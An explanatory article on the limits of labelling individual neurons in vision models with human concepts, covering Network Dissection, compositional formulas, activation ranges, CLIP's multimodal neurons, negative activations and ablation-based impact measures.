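# The limits of matching single neurons to human concepts in vision models

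## What does it mean to match a neuron to a concept?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns information about it, such as the name of the object or the kind of scene it shows. The network has many layers between input and output, and each turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers should stand for. Training adjusts the network until its answers are good, which leaves researchers with thousands of internal values and no explanation of what they represent.

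One way to build a key to a layer's neurons is to look for a concept that goes with each one. A concept here is a visual property that people have a name for, such as a colour, texture, part, object or scene. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) opens with a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on table lamps and another in an object classifier that is active on bicycle wheels. It is easy to read too much into names like these, because "goes with" can mean several different things.

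### Neurons and activation maps

In the simplest networks, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, passes it through a fixed function and outputs a single number, its activation. In a convolutional network, a neuron is a filter that slides over the whole image and computes its sum at each position, so its output is a grid of values, the activation map. High values mark the places where the filter's pattern occurs. Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and keep "neuron" for one position in it, as Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page. Most work on naming neurons treats the whole channel as one neuron, or "unit".

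A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. A neuron is one coordinate of that list. In the widely used model ViT-B/16, the list has 768 entries through most of the network and 3,072 inside the feed-forward part of each of its twelve blocks. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) takes the value of the same coordinate at every patch, which gives an activation map much like a convolutional one. For one neuron that seemed to respond to gravel, the most activating photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map was active over the road but not over the lizard.

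That result was not guaranteed, since every patch in a transformer can influence every other from the first layer on. The locality does disappear in the last layer, where a neuron that responded to shopping carts was about equally active across the whole picture. It can also weaken earlier. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in the sixteenth block of a vision-language model that responds to both circles and squares, with activity only loosely centred on the shapes, and attributes the looseness to the mixing of information between patches. Some labelling methods don't use location at all. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) pools each convolutional map into one number per image, and for transformers it uses layers where each neuron already has a single value.

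### Reading a neuron from its strongest inputs

Researchers usually study what a neuron responds to by asking which input activates it most strongly. Feucht and Bau trace this question to 2009 work by Dumitru Erhan, who started from an arbitrary image and adjusted it step by step to maximize one neuron's activation. In a network trained to read handwritten digits, the resulting images showed lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in later layers. The alternative is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most.

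Recent work still labels neurons by what activates them most strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues have a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw five pictures of it. The target network processes the pictures, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation. After ten rounds and one attempt at a more general summary, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. In one case, "weightlifting" replaced the starting label, "pool table", because it activated the neuron more strongly. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, begin with the 20 images that activate each neuron most strongly. This approach is practical because the strongest cases tend to be the clearest, and a person checking a label has to look at only a handful of pictures.

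### Network Dissection, step by step

Network Dissection turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. It requires a probing dataset, a set of images on which the researcher records activations to explain the neurons. These need not be the images used to train the network. Bau and colleagues assembled a probing dataset called Broden from five existing collections, with annotations for 1,197 concepts. Most annotations label individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

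The procedure first runs every image through the network and records each neuron's activation map. It then sets a threshold for each neuron that only 0.5% of its values exceed, counted over all positions in all images. Because the map is much coarser than the photograph, the procedure enlarges it to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid cells by weighted averaging. Pixels above the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0, producing a mask of the regions the neuron responds to most.

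Then comes the comparison. For every concept the method computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two masks share divided by the area that either of them covers:

IoU = |neuron mask ∩ concept mask| / |neuron mask ∪ concept mask|

Suppose the neuron's mask covers 50 pixels, the annotated windmills cover 80, and the two share 26. The union is 50 + 80 − 26 = 104 pixels, so the IoU is 26/104 = 0.25. Scores range from 0, for masks that share no pixels, to 1, for a perfect match. In the real procedure, the intersection and union are each totalled over the dataset, so each pair of neuron and concept gets one score rather than one per image. The totals leave out images that have no annotation of the relevant category, because not every source collection was labelled for every category.

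The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for it if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that masks of 50 and 80 pixels pass it with only six pixels in common (6/124 is about 0.048). They used the threshold to compare networks, and moving it changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable. It does not establish how much overlap makes a label good. A neuron can also pass the threshold for several concepts, but only the highest-scoring one appears as its label.

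Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement, using AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the test in more detail. People first wrote short phrases for each neuron after seeing its top image patches. Other raters then saw fifteen images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Some disagreements were partly about wording, as when people wrote "windows" and the automatic method chose "chequered". But the raters were also looking at the strongest patches, so their agreement supports the labels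 only as descriptions of what activates each neuron most strongly.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a later version of the same method. It took the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and it replaced the hand-made annotations with a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. It kept the IoU cut-off at 4%.

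### From a single concept to a formula

A neuron that is active on both windmills and lighthouses will score poorly against either concept alone. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore replaces the single concept with a logical formula that combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The formula's mask is computed pixel by pixel, and the IoU is then calculated as before.

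If the windmill example also includes 20 lighthouse pixels, none of them windmill, and 16 of them lie inside the neuron's mask, then "windmill OR lighthouse" covers 100 pixels and shares 42 with the neuron. The IoU rises from 0.25 to 42/108, or 0.39. AND helps by removing parts of the concept where the neuron is inactive. If 40 of the 80 windmill pixels are white, and 24 of those lie inside the neuron's mask, then "windmill AND white" has an IoU of 24/66, or 0.36.

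The number of possible formulas makes an exhaustive search difficult. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that one would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which first scores each concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with every available concept, scores the results, keeps the ten best again, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. The search is quick, but it can miss the best formula if that formula builds on a concept that had only a mediocre score on its own.

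Their network was a ResNet-18, a convolutional model, trained to recognise scenes, and they explained the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. For neuron 483, the search returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which is enough to pass the usual cut-off. A formula of length three raises the score to 0.12, and one of length ten, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, raises it to 0.17. The neuron responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the closest single word. Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some of this gain may not reflect better explanations, because longer formulas can inflate the score artificially, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding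 of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

### Three claims behind one name

Someone who calls a neuron a windmill detector could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They could mean that windmills appear where the neuron activates most strongly, that the presence of windmills predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range, or that the network uses the neuron to recognize windmills.

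Network Dissection and its compositional successor measure how much a concept overlaps with a neuron's strongest activations. Even this claim has two parts, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

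| Proposed label | Active images that show the concept | Images of the concept that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A person who sees only the images that activate a neuron most strongly can judge only the first column of figures (recall), where "animal" does as well as "pet". IoU separates the two labels because it also penalises a label for images that fit it but don't activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues test for such failures directly by generating new pictures of a proposed concept and counting how often the neuron becomes highly active. The top images for one neuron in a ResNet-18 had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", but generated pictures of the coats activated it 98% of the time and pictures of the beards 26%. A label suggested by a neuron's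 strongest images can therefore be wrong about what in those images activates it.

To predict a neuron's activations over their whole range, a label must do more than describe the highest ones. Oikarinen and colleagues say an explanation should approximate, in human terms, the function that turns an input into the neuron's activation. A neuron might have activations around 9 on windmills, around 5 on suspension bridges and near 0 on everything else. If windmills fill its top 0.5%, "windmill" is an excellent label for its highest activations. But anyone who used that label to predict the neuron's response to a photograph of a suspension bridge would guess near 0, when the actual value is around 5. Network Dissection cannot detect this error, because its mask treats all of the other 99.5% of values as "off".

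A neuron can match a concept's outline poorly and still predict fairly well whether the concept is present. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found a neuron in a scene classifier whose best match was "airplane", with an IoU of only 9.0%. Yet when they applied a simple threshold to its highest activation in each image, it separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups), on a dataset the network had not trained on. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) accordingly treats methods that measure spatial alignment, the overlap in location between activations and concepts, as complementary to methods that measure correlation between a concept's presence and a neuron's activation, and does not rank one kind above the other.

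Testing whether the network uses a neuron requires intervening on the neuron and measuring the effect, because matching images to activations can't show this. Bau and colleagues (2020) forced chosen neurons to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell each type of scene from all the others. The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, out of 512 in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed.

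This is good evidence that the network depends on those neurons to recognise ski resorts, but less direct evidence that it depends on them *for snow*. Setting a neuron to zero removes its weak activations along with its strong ones, and the label describes only the strong ones. Mu and Andreas changed the input instead. One neuron that contributes heavily to the scene "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue, and when they turned the water in a picture blue, the network's prediction switched to "grotto". They still caution against treating such explanations as causal proof.

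Work on a language model shows that an explanation can score well for matching a neuron's activations even when changing the neuron has little effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored among the best for matching activations. On new text, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that the explanations covered, and the explanations covered half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. The team then replaced a neuron's value with the one it takes on a different input. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with one from a prompt about another year should change the model's answer. The team found that these replacements had little or no causal effect.

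### Two limits to test

There are two objections to naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly, and both are empirical claims that could be wrong or exaggerated.

One objection to naming a neuron after what activates it most strongly is that it may respond to other concepts at weaker activations, so the name describes only part of its behaviour. La Rosa and colleagues made this argument in 2023. They replaced Network Dissection's single threshold with a lower and an upper bound, so that each range of activations can have its own best formula. For the objection to hold, the formulas for the weaker ranges must differ from the one at the peak and fit better than chance. Ji and colleagues doubt that the weaker ranges are worth examining, arguing that low activations lead to ambiguous readings.

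The other claim is that many neurons match no human concept well at any strength. How many depends heavily on the criterion, and a low score can have several causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated concepts. It may have no clear function. Ji and colleagues object that labelling methods assume every neuron has one, when some may be redundant. The vocabulary may also be incomplete, since a neuron cannot be matched to a concept that is missing from the probing dataset. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures show that all three have vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

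## What does a neuron respond to below its strongest activations?

A search for matching concepts returns the best-overlapping formula for any set of pixels, even a random one. Labeling a neuron's weaker activations is therefore easy, and the hard part is telling which of those labels random activations would also have received.

### Five ranges for every neuron

La Rosa and colleagues, who proposed giving each activation range its own formula, tested the idea on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They probed it with ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with annotated objects. For each neuron in the last layer, they collected the non-zero activations over the whole dataset and sorted them into five groups with K-means. This algorithm assigns each value to the group with the nearest average, recomputes the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The smallest and largest values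 in each group were the bounds of its range.

A mask for a middle range leaves out both the neuron's strongest and weakest activations. For each of the five masks, the team searched formulas of up to three concepts for the one with the highest IoU.

K-means makes it less likely that a boundary between ranges will split the values a neuron takes on for a single concept, such as cars. Fixed percentiles would have been simpler, but they could put half of the car pixels in one range and half in the next, and other concepts might then score higher than "car" in both. K-means still doesn't guarantee that similar values share a meaning. Using five ranges is also a practical choice. When the team tried more, the scores dropped slightly and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

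Five searches per neuron would have taken too long with the existing method, which needed more than an hour for a single range. It spent most of that time calculating exact overlaps for formulas that could not have had the highest score. La Rosa and colleagues first estimated each formula's score from information that is quick to compute, such as the size of each concept's mask and the smallest box that encloses it. The estimate never falls below the true score, so the search can safely skip any formula whose estimate is already too low. In a test on 100 neurons, the average number of exact calculations fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time fell to less than two minutes.

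### Why the weakest activations score best

The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and fell step by step to 0.09 in the highest. Taken at face value, this would mean a neuron's weakest activations match human concepts three times as well as its strongest.

In the two lowest of the five activation ranges, many labels were just colours joined by OR, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours plus something equally widespread, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few labels recurred across many neurons. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks, whose neurons have not had the chance to specialise, and all five ranges received labels of this kind. The search falls back on these default labels when activations are random, so a range that receives one is considered unspecialised. Among 128 randomly chosen neurons in the trained ResNet-18, 93% of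 the lowest ranges were unspecialised, as were 37% of the second-lowest and almost none of the higher ones.

A little arithmetic shows why default labels look the way they do, and why they score so well. Suppose a range covers a share *a* of all pixels, a label covers a share *b*, and the two have nothing to do with each other. They will still overlap by accident on a share *ab*, so the expected score is

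IoU by chance = ab / (a + b − ab)

If the range covers 40% of the pixels and the label covers 50%, chance gives a score of 0.20/0.70, about 0.29. If each covers only 1%, chance gives about 0.005. A score of 0.27 for a large mask can therefore be no better than chance, while 0.09 for a small one can be many times the chance score. The chance score also rises with *b* for any value of *a*, so when activations are random, the best-scoring label is the one that covers the most pixels. Joining three common colours with OR can produce a label that covers many pixels.

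A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so in a layer that ends with one, the weakest activations are also the closest to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer without a ReLU, in the convolutional network DenseNet-161. This layer provides a useful check because its activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle of the scale.

| Activation range | IoU, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, ResNet-18 | IoU, DenseNet-161 | Unspecialised, DenseNet-161 |
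|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

In both networks, the default labels are concentrated in the activation ranges near zero, wherever those ranges fall among the five, and these ranges also have the highest scores. For ResNet-18, the five scores average 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the usual method, which looks only at the strongest activations. Most of that apparent improvement comes from the two ranges where the labels are least meaningful.

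The other measures in the study are vulnerable to the same problem. One of them compares the neuron's activations before and after hiding everything in an image except the regions that the label covers. If the label captures what drives the neuron, the activations should change little. The lowest range, with its default labels, scored 0.64 on this measure, and the highest range scored 0.58. The lowest range may have scored higher simply because keeping the black, blue and grey parts of a photograph leaves most of it visible.

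For their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the five-range analysis on 512 neurons of a scene-trained ResNet-18 and found the same decline, from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. They also compared labels based on human annotations with labels based on outlines drawn by a segmentation model. In the lowest range, the two versions differed by one word in an otherwise fixed formula, with "building" in one and "person" in the other. They disregarded the difference because neither word described anything the neuron responded to.

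This partly supports Ji and colleagues, who doubted that low activations were worth interpreting. They are mostly right about the very lowest range of a ReLU layer, but activations in that range are not necessarily random. A default label means only that a search using this vocabulary and formulas of three concepts found nothing better than it would find for noise. A neuron that responded weakly but consistently to something ADE20K does not annotate would also get a default label.

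### Streets, windmills and closets

From the middle range upwards, default labels almost disappear, and the scores are close to the score at the peak. In ResNet-18, the formulas for the middle range account for 33% of the activations in it, compared with 22% at the top. Part of that difference is again due to size, since larger masks overlap more with everything. But the labels are no longer the ones an untrained network would receive, so they are worth comparing with the label at the peak.

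Sometimes a neuron's weaker activations match a broader version of the concept that its strongest activations match. Neuron 455 responds to streets in every range, and as its activation rises, the formula describes streets in more and more specific surroundings. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialisation. They observed it in layers with a ReLU, where weaker activations tended to go with broad concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with specific, more complex objects. The usual label for a neuron like 455 is too narrow, because it names only the kind of street that activates the neuron most, when other streets activate it too.

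Within a single picture, the weaker activations also often lie around the object that the stronger ones cover. This is harder to interpret, because the measurement alone would produce some of this pattern. The last layer of a ResNet-18 divides a standard-size photograph into only seven by seven cells, and the method enlarges that grid by interpolation. A single cell with a high value then becomes a smooth peak surrounded by a ring of middling values. If the peak is on a house, part of the ring will fall on the sky.

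Neuron 368, by contrast, has formulas that feature windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, and nothing obvious connects them. Calling it a windmill detector would leave out most of what makes it active. The researchers checked the labels of 128 neurons by hand and judged that only about 15% had related labels in every range, though they warn that this judgement is subjective.

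Some further evidence suggests that the labels for middle ranges don't just reflect one dataset's annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin found that human annotations and the segmentation model agreed on 82% of the concepts in the middle range, compared with 56% at the peak. Many of the disagreements at the peak were between close synonyms or closely related concepts, such as "CD player" and "video player". Broad concepts are easier to agree on, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the middle labels are better, but it does show that most of them stay the same when the images are annotated differently. In a network trained to tell bird species apart, the same study found general concepts such as water and sky in the lower ranges, and neurons whose higher ranges were associated with particular species, colours and parts of birds.

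The exact wording of any one formula is less reliable. In their work on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "white" can, 10–40% of the explanations from beam search were not the best available. A neuron may therefore appear to change concepts between ranges partly because the search missed a better formula in one of them. This could explain a shift between similar concepts, such as "house" and "building", but is unlikely to explain one from windmills to closets.

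La Rosa and colleagues also looked at how the labels of 100 neurons changed as they widened the activation range in steps, from the usual top 0.5% to the top half of the values. Colours became more common in the labels, and objects became rarer. They argue that size alone cannot explain this, because colours and objects have similar average areas in the dataset. Their explanation is that neurons respond to different concepts at different strengths. But default labels also consist of colours, and widening the range adds more activations near zero, which would pull the labels towards colours even if the neuron responded to only one thing. The separate formulas for the middle ranges are better evidence for their explanation, because the masks for those ranges leave out the near-zero values.

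Neurons in language models show similar shifts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a neuron whose examples tend to be about world news near the lower end of its activation range and about science and technology near the upper end. It also describes neurons that respond to several concepts at the same strengths. Dividing such a neuron's activations into ranges would not separate its concepts, wherever the boundaries were set.

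### How soon the usual label stops fitting

A more direct way to test a label is to move down the list of images and see how far the label still fits. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) did this for their own labels in *CLIP-Dissect*. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to rate how well any word fits any image. The method averages a neuron's activation map into one number per image, ranks the images by that number, and picks the word that best fits the top images. It counts only the first 100, with almost equal weight.

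The two researchers made this choice deliberately. They had also tried comparing the neuron with each word over the full set of images, using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree. This produced poor labels, probably because the many images that barely activate a neuron influenced the result too much. So their labels describe a neuron's strongest activations well partly because the method leaves out the weaker ones.

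Researchers took the neurons with the clearest labels in two networks, ranked images by how strongly they activated each neuron, and displayed random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colours continued to fit further down the ranking than labels for objects and scenes.

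These were the most interpretable neurons in their layers, so the average neuron would probably do worse. But the test is also harsher than it looks, as Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge, because the dataset contains few images of any one complex concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. If a neuron detected one class perfectly, that class's 50 images would fill the top 0.1% of its activations. The top 1% contains 500 images, so at least 450 of them would have to show something else, even if the neuron hardly responded to them. Colour descriptions stay accurate at lower activations at least partly because the dataset contains many more red things than, for instance, nurseries.

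A percentile gives only an image's rank. The neuron's activation at the 1% mark might be almost as high as at the very top, or it might be close to zero. To learn what a neuron responds to at half its maximum activation, researchers have to choose images by activation rather than by rank.

### The Donald Trump neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) chose images in this way and then sorted them by hand. They studied the part of CLIP that processes images, where some neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. One responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

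They divided the neuron's activations, from most negative to most positive, into steps of equal width and drew a fixed number of images for each step. Strong activations are so much rarer than weak ones that nearly all of a random sample would have come from around zero. They had to search millions of images to fill the outermost steps. A person then sorted about 650 of the selected images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

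The neuron's activations are given in standard deviations from zero, where a standard deviation measures how widely its values usually spread. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron also responds to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of people who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker activations.

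To compare individuals more carefully, Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of well-known people giving a speech at a microphone, removed images without a clear view of the face, and took the Trump neuron's median activation for each person. The ranking roughly followed how closely one would associate each person with Trump. They describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations whose highest peak is the person it is named after.

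At lower strengths, then, this neuron responds to things you could guess from its name. The label "Trump" is incomplete, but it doesn't mislead as "windmill" does for neuron 368. Similarly, another CLIP neuron responds most strongly to words and images connected with mental illness, and at low to middle strengths to ordinary negative emotions such as sadness.

The team sorted more than 400 images for an Africa neuron, again without seeing the activations. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and similar national markers. At medium strength, the images mostly had in common the ethnicity of the people in them. Of the neurons the team had studied closely, this was the first with what they call a "distinct regime change" between medium and strong activations.

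Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so in everyday use this neuron would respond to people's appearance much more often than to a flag. Somebody who looked only at its top images would give it a harmless geographical name and miss the behaviour most relevant to a bias audit.

Human sorting avoids one weakness of IoU, since nobody has to outline anything and sorters can use any category they can think of. But the sorters made up the categories with a guess about the neuron already in mind. The charts also give the share of images at each activation strength that belong to a category, not the share of a category's images that reach each strength. If most images of a rare subject left the neuron near zero, they would be hard to notice among the many other images there. Goh and colleagues also picked these neurons because they were interesting. The three cases show that a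 neuron's weaker responses can be closely related to its peak or quite different from it, but not how often each happens.

### Below zero

The weighted sum that a neuron computes can also be negative. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so they don't reach the next layer and can't be measured from the layer's output. Goh and colleagues looked at the values before the ReLU and found that many of the negative ones were interpretable too.

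The images that pushed the Trump neuron furthest below zero showed musicians such as Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four images in the sorted sample related to black and gay rights, too few to support a conclusion, so the researchers searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and chose ten of the top pictures for each without looking at the activations. When they then measured the neuron's responses, the activations were reliably about three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols had the strongest effect. Rainbow flags and photographs of King produced activations of −4 or lower, while a picture of several teenagers with raised fists reached only about −2.5.

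The mental-illness neuron's negative images showed sports, exercise and music events. In both cases, the negative images look like a loose opposite of the positive ones, so they help show what the neuron has learned. But the ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so a layer that reads the neuron's output receives the same number for a rainbow flag as for anything else below zero.

The DenseNet figures suggest that negative activations often have recognisable content, at least where there is no ReLU. In that network, 5% of the lowest activation ranges were unspecialised, the same share as for the highest ranges, and the lowest ranges had a slightly higher average IoU (0.14 compared with 0.11). La Rosa and colleagues conclude that activations near zero get default labels, while those further from zero in either direction get specific ones. Labelling such a neuron only by its highest activations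 leaves out its lowest ones, which match human concepts about as well.

Neuroscientists have recently found something similar in animals. A biological neuron's firing rate can't be negative, but many neurons fire steadily even when there is nothing to see, and an image can push them below that baseline. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from macaque monkeys in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and V4, a later visual area. They then trained a network, or "digital twin", to predict each neuron's responses, which let them screen 1.2 million photographs, far more than they could show a monkey. Many of the neurons had one visual feature that raised their activity and a different one that lowered it.

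Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used words to describe both ends of each neuron's response range. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response and, if the neuron had a suitable baseline, the 15 with the lowest. A language model wrote detailed captions for the photographs and condensed each set of captions into a short description. An image generator then drew new pictures from the description, and the digital twin predicted how the neuron would respond to them. Because it is hard to specify exact positions and angles in words, the team also searched for the best rotation, size and placement of each picture. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random photographs.

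In V4, the best picture from the description of the high end of a neuron's responses pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 8.8% for random photographs. Descriptions of the low end worked just as well, pushing 97.6% of the neurons tested below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random photographs. In V1, descriptions of the high end worked equally well, but descriptions of the low end succeeded for only 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. Lad and colleagues suspect that a feature as basic as an exact orientation is hard to describe in ordinary language, or that too many different things suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover them.

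All of these are predictions from the digital twins, and nobody has yet shown the generated pictures to a monkey. The photographs, the captioning model, the image generator and part of the digital twins also draw largely on ImageNet-style images, so they may agree with one another more than they should.

Good descriptions of a neuron's two extremes still leave out most of its responses, which lie in between. Karantzas and colleagues arranged natural images by how much they resembled the feature that excites a monkey neuron and the feature that suppresses it. The neuron's activity changed gradually and almost linearly from one end to the other. A middling response from such a neuron therefore needs no separate concept, because it marks an image that lies somewhere between the two features.

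## Do a neuron's weaker activations affect what the network does?

A label that describes only a neuron's strongest activations can miss part of what the neuron contributes to the output, because weaker activations also feed into later layers. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a neuron that takes the value 9 on windmills and 5 on suspension bridges passes on more than half as much for a bridge as for a windmill. A small contribution can still disappear if other neurons outweigh it or a later ReLU sets the sum to zero. Finding out how much of the weaker activity reaches the output requires an experiment.

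### Removing one neuron at a time

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ran such an experiment on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in turn, they set that neuron to zero, ran the validation images through the altered network, and compared its answers with the original network's.

Their measure of a neuron's impact on an image *x* combines accuracy with loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability:

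I(x) = ½ × [ (C(x) − C₀(x)) / ΣC + (L₀(x) − L(x)) / ΣL ]

Here C is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, L is the loss, and the subscript 0 marks values with the neuron set to zero. ΣC and ΣL are sums over all images, computed with the original network. The impact is positive when the neuron helps and negative when it does harm.

To find out how much of this comes from the strongest activations, Oikarinen and Weng ranked the images by the average of the neuron's activation map. They then defined Top Impact as the share of the total that belongs to the highest-ranked fraction β, ignoring plus and minus signs:

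TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

On average over all neurons, the top 10% of images accounted for 31% of the impact, compared with the 10% expected if every image mattered equally. The top half accounted for 77%, and the top 0.2% for only 1.5%. That 0.2% is 100 images, the number CLIP-Dissect uses to label a neuron. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions of neurons, uses 15 images, and these accounted for less than 0.3%.

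Subtracting each of these cumulative figures from the next gives the share for each part of the ranking. Dividing that share by the number of images in that part shows how much each image matters on average.

| Images, ranked by the neuron's activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
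| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 |

An image in the top 0.2% of a neuron's activations has about 17 times the impact of one in the bottom half. But these images are so rare that most of the total impact comes from images that activate the neuron moderately.

The strongest activations account for more of the impact in later layers. In the first convolutional layer, the impact was spread almost evenly, with the top 0.2% of images accounting for 0.3% of it, the top 10% for 12%, and the top half for 55%. In the last stage of the network, the figures were 2.0%, 39% and 85%. Labels for the strongest activations therefore leave out less in late layers, where researchers use them most.

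Some of the evenness in early layers may come from ranking images by a neuron's average activation. An early activation map has thousands of positions, so a neuron that detects edges can respond strongly to a single edge in an image while its average stays low. The effect of that strong response is then attributed to a weakly activating image. This can't happen at the end of the last stage, because ResNet-50 itself averages each map before classifying the image.

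### Small effects and misleading zeros

Ignoring the signs of the impacts keeps the shares between 0 and 100%, but small effects then add up even when they point in opposite directions. For example, a neuron might improve the result by 5 units on each of 10 images and change it by 0.1 on each of another 990, half the time for the better and half for the worse. The 10 images account for 50 of 149 units, or about a third, if signs are ignored, but for all of the total if signs are included, because the small effects cancel out.

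The right count depends on what the label is for. Predicting every change in the output requires including the small effects, but someone who wants to know what the neuron contributes to the network's success could ignore effects that help and harm equally often. Top Impact can't distinguish small but consistent contributions from random ones.

Setting a neuron to zero removes the information its value conveyed about the input, but it can also affect the network by putting a misleading value in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. A zero can make the network treat one input like another, or it can conflict with the values of other neurons and produce a state that never occurred in training.

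Li and Janson keep spoofing low by searching for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output on every input. No constant carries information about a particular input, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero.

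Their components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than single neurons, so the 11% doesn't carry over to ResNet-50, though the same kind of bias probably does. Suppose a neuron in the last layer averages 0.4 across all images. On an image where its activation is also 0.4, that value carries no information specific to the image, but setting it to zero still shifts the output. If the replacement value were 0.4 instead, this image would show no impact, and the measured impact would be concentrated on images where the activation was far from its average. Top Impact therefore probably overstates how much information a neuron's ordinary activations give the network.

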